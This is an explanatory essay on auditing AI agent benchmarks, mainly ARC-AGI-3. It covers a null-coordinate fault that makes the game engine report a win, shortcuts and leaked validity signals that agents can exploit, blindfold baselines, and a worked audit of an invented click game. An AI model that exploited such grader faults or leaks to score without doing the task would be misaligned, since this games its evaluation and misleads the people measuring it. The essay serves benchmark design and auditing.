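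A single action can't complete a game of six or more levels, so "solved" must mean either that the agent completed one level or that Liew's program counted some reply as a win. The repeated-action results have the same problem, since Liew gives human baselines of 350 to 1,843 actions for those eight games. In ls20, the supposed solution is to press one arrow key 129 times. Since 129 is 3 × 43 and the player has three lives, the program may have run out of steps three times and counted the end of the game as a win.

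Liew also describes a fault in version 0.9.8 of ARC Prize's software. When Liew sent a click with both coordinates set to null, the game engine failed while converting them. The surrounding library caught the error and returned a win. This happened in 18 of the 25 games on a local copy, and Liew didn't confirm it on the competition server.

Liew states that the agent's own scores don't depend on this fault, but there are reasons to doubt it:

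- In the game ft09, the software logged an error just before the win in all four runs that Liew examined. Liew acknowledges that the way the agent won is unconfirmed.
- The search for short solutions tried seven actions at each step, so it counted a click as one action instead of 4,096 different ones. It may have sent no coordinates at all.
- Random play's failure to win any game in 200 actions makes sense if the random player sent proper coordinates and so never triggered the fault.

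Liew describes the faulty click in one place as null and in another as a click at (0,0), an ordinary position in the corner of the frame. The difference matters because the code of ARC Prize's sample game changes a missing coordinate to 0 but passes an explicit null to the conversion step.

The samples are also small. Liew's agent solved between one and four games in each of eight runs, and ft09 was the only game it solved every time. Liew also reads a Kaggle leaderboard score of 0.30 as 30%. Other scores on that leaderboard, such as 16.53 and 75.56, are percentages, so the score was very probably 0.30%.

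The audit therefore doesn't show that trivial strategies win the public games. Its most useful finding is the null-coordinate fault. If Liew is right about this fault, a solver could score without playing, and random play with properly formed clicks would never have exposed it.

### What an outsider can audit

ARC Prize agrees with Liew that scores on the public games don't measure intelligence, but for a different reason. *ARC-AGI-3* presents these games as a demonstration of the format. The public games lack many of the private games' mechanics, and ARC Prize never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

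Later results support this policy. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels with a score of 99.9. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes agents that never saw the benchmark's name or the games' real codes, but warns that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

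Under this policy, outsiders can't test the games that matter most. *Continual-ARC* (2026) instead used 28 new games that AI agents wrote on ARC Prize's engine. Such games can reveal faults in the shared software, but not a mistake in the code of one private game. The public games are still worth auditing. Eight use only clicks and 13 use both clicks and keys, so 21 of the 25 have the large action space in which a validity signal saves the most.

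### Solvers that can't see the task

An auditor can also run a blindfold baseline, a solver without some of the information the task is supposed to require. If it still scores well, its score must come from something else.

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and has to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" by walking around and looking. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested programs that saw only the question. One of them found the same or the most similar question in the training data and gave that question's most common answer. It was right 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always giving the most common answer overall. The best agent that moved through the house got 54% when it started 10 steps from the object and 44% when it started 50 steps away.

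The dataset's designers had tried to prevent this by removing questions with very predictable answers. But only six of the 933 test questions were new, and the remaining answers were still uneven. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk point out in *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) that half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were grey. According to *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), a program that couldn't see its surroundings still answered better than every other method compared, although it navigated no better than random, which a separate navigation score would have shown.

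Thomason and colleagues ran a test closer to the timing bar case. They replaced the pictures and instructions with zeros, so the agent knew only its previous action and which moves were available. If "forward" was missing, for example, the agent was facing a wall. The table gives results in buildings the agents had not seen in training.

| Navigation task | Simple published baseline | Previous action and available moves only | Full model |
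|---|---|---|---|
| Matterport, success | 16.3% | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| THOR-Nav, success | 1.5% | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Embodied QA, final distance from target | 4.21 m | 4.53 m | 4.17 m |

In Matterport, where the agent follows written directions through scans of real homes, the nearly blind agent came within 2.5 percentage points of the full model when both were trained by always following the correct route. When the agents learned from their own moves instead, the nearly blind agent's score fell to 3.2%. Thomason and colleagues left the list of available moves in place throughout, so their results don't show how much it contributed to the score.

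Careful design can prevent a model from doing well when part of the input is hidden. IQUAD, another dataset, uses randomly generated rooms so that a model needs both the question and the picture. The full model answered 88% of questions correctly. It got 44% with only the picture and 42% with only the question, the latter matching the score from always choosing the most common answer.

An ARC-AGI-3 auditor could replace each frame with a random code, as Yao and colleagues did with the text of adventure games. The solver could then recognise a frame it had seen before, but not the objects in it. The auditor would have to mask the timing bar before assigning the codes. A stricter test would show the solver only whether the frame had changed. If a solver completes a later level efficiently in either test, that level is probably not testing what the designers intended.

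### Changing the interface

A low score can also mislead if the solver struggles with something other than the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that each state was a short string of text instead of a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, in a mean of 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. The medians were 24 for the model and 23 for people. At launch, the model's preview version had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

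This suggests that much of the difficulty came from seeing the grid, but the comparison is imprecise. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, and the text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial puzzles. The new interface also preserved the model's reasoning between turns, listed the legal actions and gave the number of steps remaining in a separate field. The model no longer had to work out what a timing bar was, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer feedback. An auditor could separate these effects by keeping the grid and adding the other changes one at a time.

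Battleday and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their own benchmark of 70 text games. They gave Gemini the rules and winning condition of each game, but no strategy, and changed nothing else. It won 69 games, compared with 18 without the rules, so discovering the rules was evidently most of the difficulty. The same test could help find leaks, because a solver that does equally well with and without the rules may never have needed to discover them.

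### Checklists for agent benchmarks

General audits of agent benchmarks have become more common since 2025, but they tend to focus on how a benchmark sets up and grades tasks. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. It classifies shortcuts, which would include the preview's timing bar, as failures of task validity.

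*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that an agent could pass by a shortcut, 19 of them because of exposed hidden state or faults in the evaluation software. Several agents solved such tasks without the shortcut, but the paper argues that this doesn't make the tasks valid, since the next agent may take it. The paper recommends a new audit after every change to the task, the software or the scoring. By that standard, all 15 public ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize revised in April 2026 needed a new audit.

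*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer tasks, checks each task by having two people complete it, several leading models attempt it, and coding agents write tests designed to exploit the grader. The designers also read records of the models' attempts to look for solutions they hadn't expected. Such records would have been useful in the preview, where StochasticGoose's behavior was clearer from its clicks than from its score.

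### Auditing an invented click game

Suppose a designer builds a click game with a board of 64 positions. Twelve positions hold tiles with different symbols, and a panel above the board shows five symbols in a row, one of them twice. To complete the level, the player must click the matching tiles in order. Only the four tiles whose symbols appear in the panel register presses, and pressing them has no visible effect until the level is complete. The level restarts after five presses in the wrong order or after 16 clicks of any kind.

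A random player wins about one attempt in 440,000, so the level should pass the Foundation's limit easily.

The designer can see from the code which clicks the game accepts. Clicking each position once from a fresh start produces four accepted clicks and 60 rejected ones, and the designer compares everything in the replies:

| Signal | Accepted click | Rejected click | Reveals validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
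| Board | No change | No change | No |
| Timing bar | Loses a step | Loses a step | No |
| Available actions | Click | Click | No |
| Game state and levels completed | No change | No change | No |
| Number of frames | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Debugging message | "ok" | Blank | Yes |
| Reply time | About 0.5 ms longer | Shorter | Yes, after repeated timings |

The extra frame is left over from an animation the designer removed. Producing it takes the extra 0.5 ms, so deleting it removes both signals.

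Testing single clicks can miss signals that take several clicks to appear. In this game, the bar refills early if the player makes five wrong presses before using all 16 clicks. The early refill also depends on whether presses are valid, but the designer leaves it in because a random player would see it only about once in 600 attempts. The designer also sends a click with null coordinates, a click at coordinate 70 and an action that doesn't exist. Each should return an error without changing the game.

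The next test uses an agent that ignores the symbols and clicks at random, but never returns to a position once it knows that the game rejected a click there. The rules for using up steps stay the same in every version, so only the information changes. These are the calculated chances of completing the level within 5,000 clicks:

| What the reply contains | Chance of completing the level |
|---|---|
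| Extra frame and message | 62% |
| Message only | 62% |
| Extra frame only | 62% |
| Neither | 0.07% |

Removing one signal has no effect because the other carries the same information, much as the descriptions and the command list did in ALFWorld.

To check whether the agent depends on the message, the designer can delete the extra frame and make "ok" appear for four decorative tiles instead of the four that work. If the agent does depend on it, after about 80 clicks it should be clicking only those decorative tiles.

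Even with both signals removed, an agent that clicks at random among the 12 tiles has a 22% chance of completing the level in 5,000 clicks. The tiles are easy to distinguish from the background, so the agent wastes far fewer clicks than it would by clicking anywhere on the screen. Hiding the tiles would make the game worse for people, but the designer could require a longer sequence to make random success less likely.

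Finally, ten new players try the game with the two signals and another ten try it without them. Suppose nine in each group complete the level, because the panel shows them what they need to know. Removing the signals lowers the agent's success rate by about 62 percentage points but doesn't change the players' rate, so the extra frame and the message are leaks.

Ten people per group is enough to notice if the game has become unplayable, but not to detect a moderate drop in the completion rate. If 90% of people in both groups can complete the level, the designer would need about 70 people per group to measure the difference to within 10 percentage points. Comparing how many clicks people take would give the designer more information from each person.

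How much these leaks matter depends on the scoring. If people typically need 12 clicks, ARC-AGI-3's cut-off would stop the agent after 60, before it had tried every position. Under the preview's limit of 96,000 actions, the agent would almost certainly complete the level with the signals but would have about a 1.4% chance without them.
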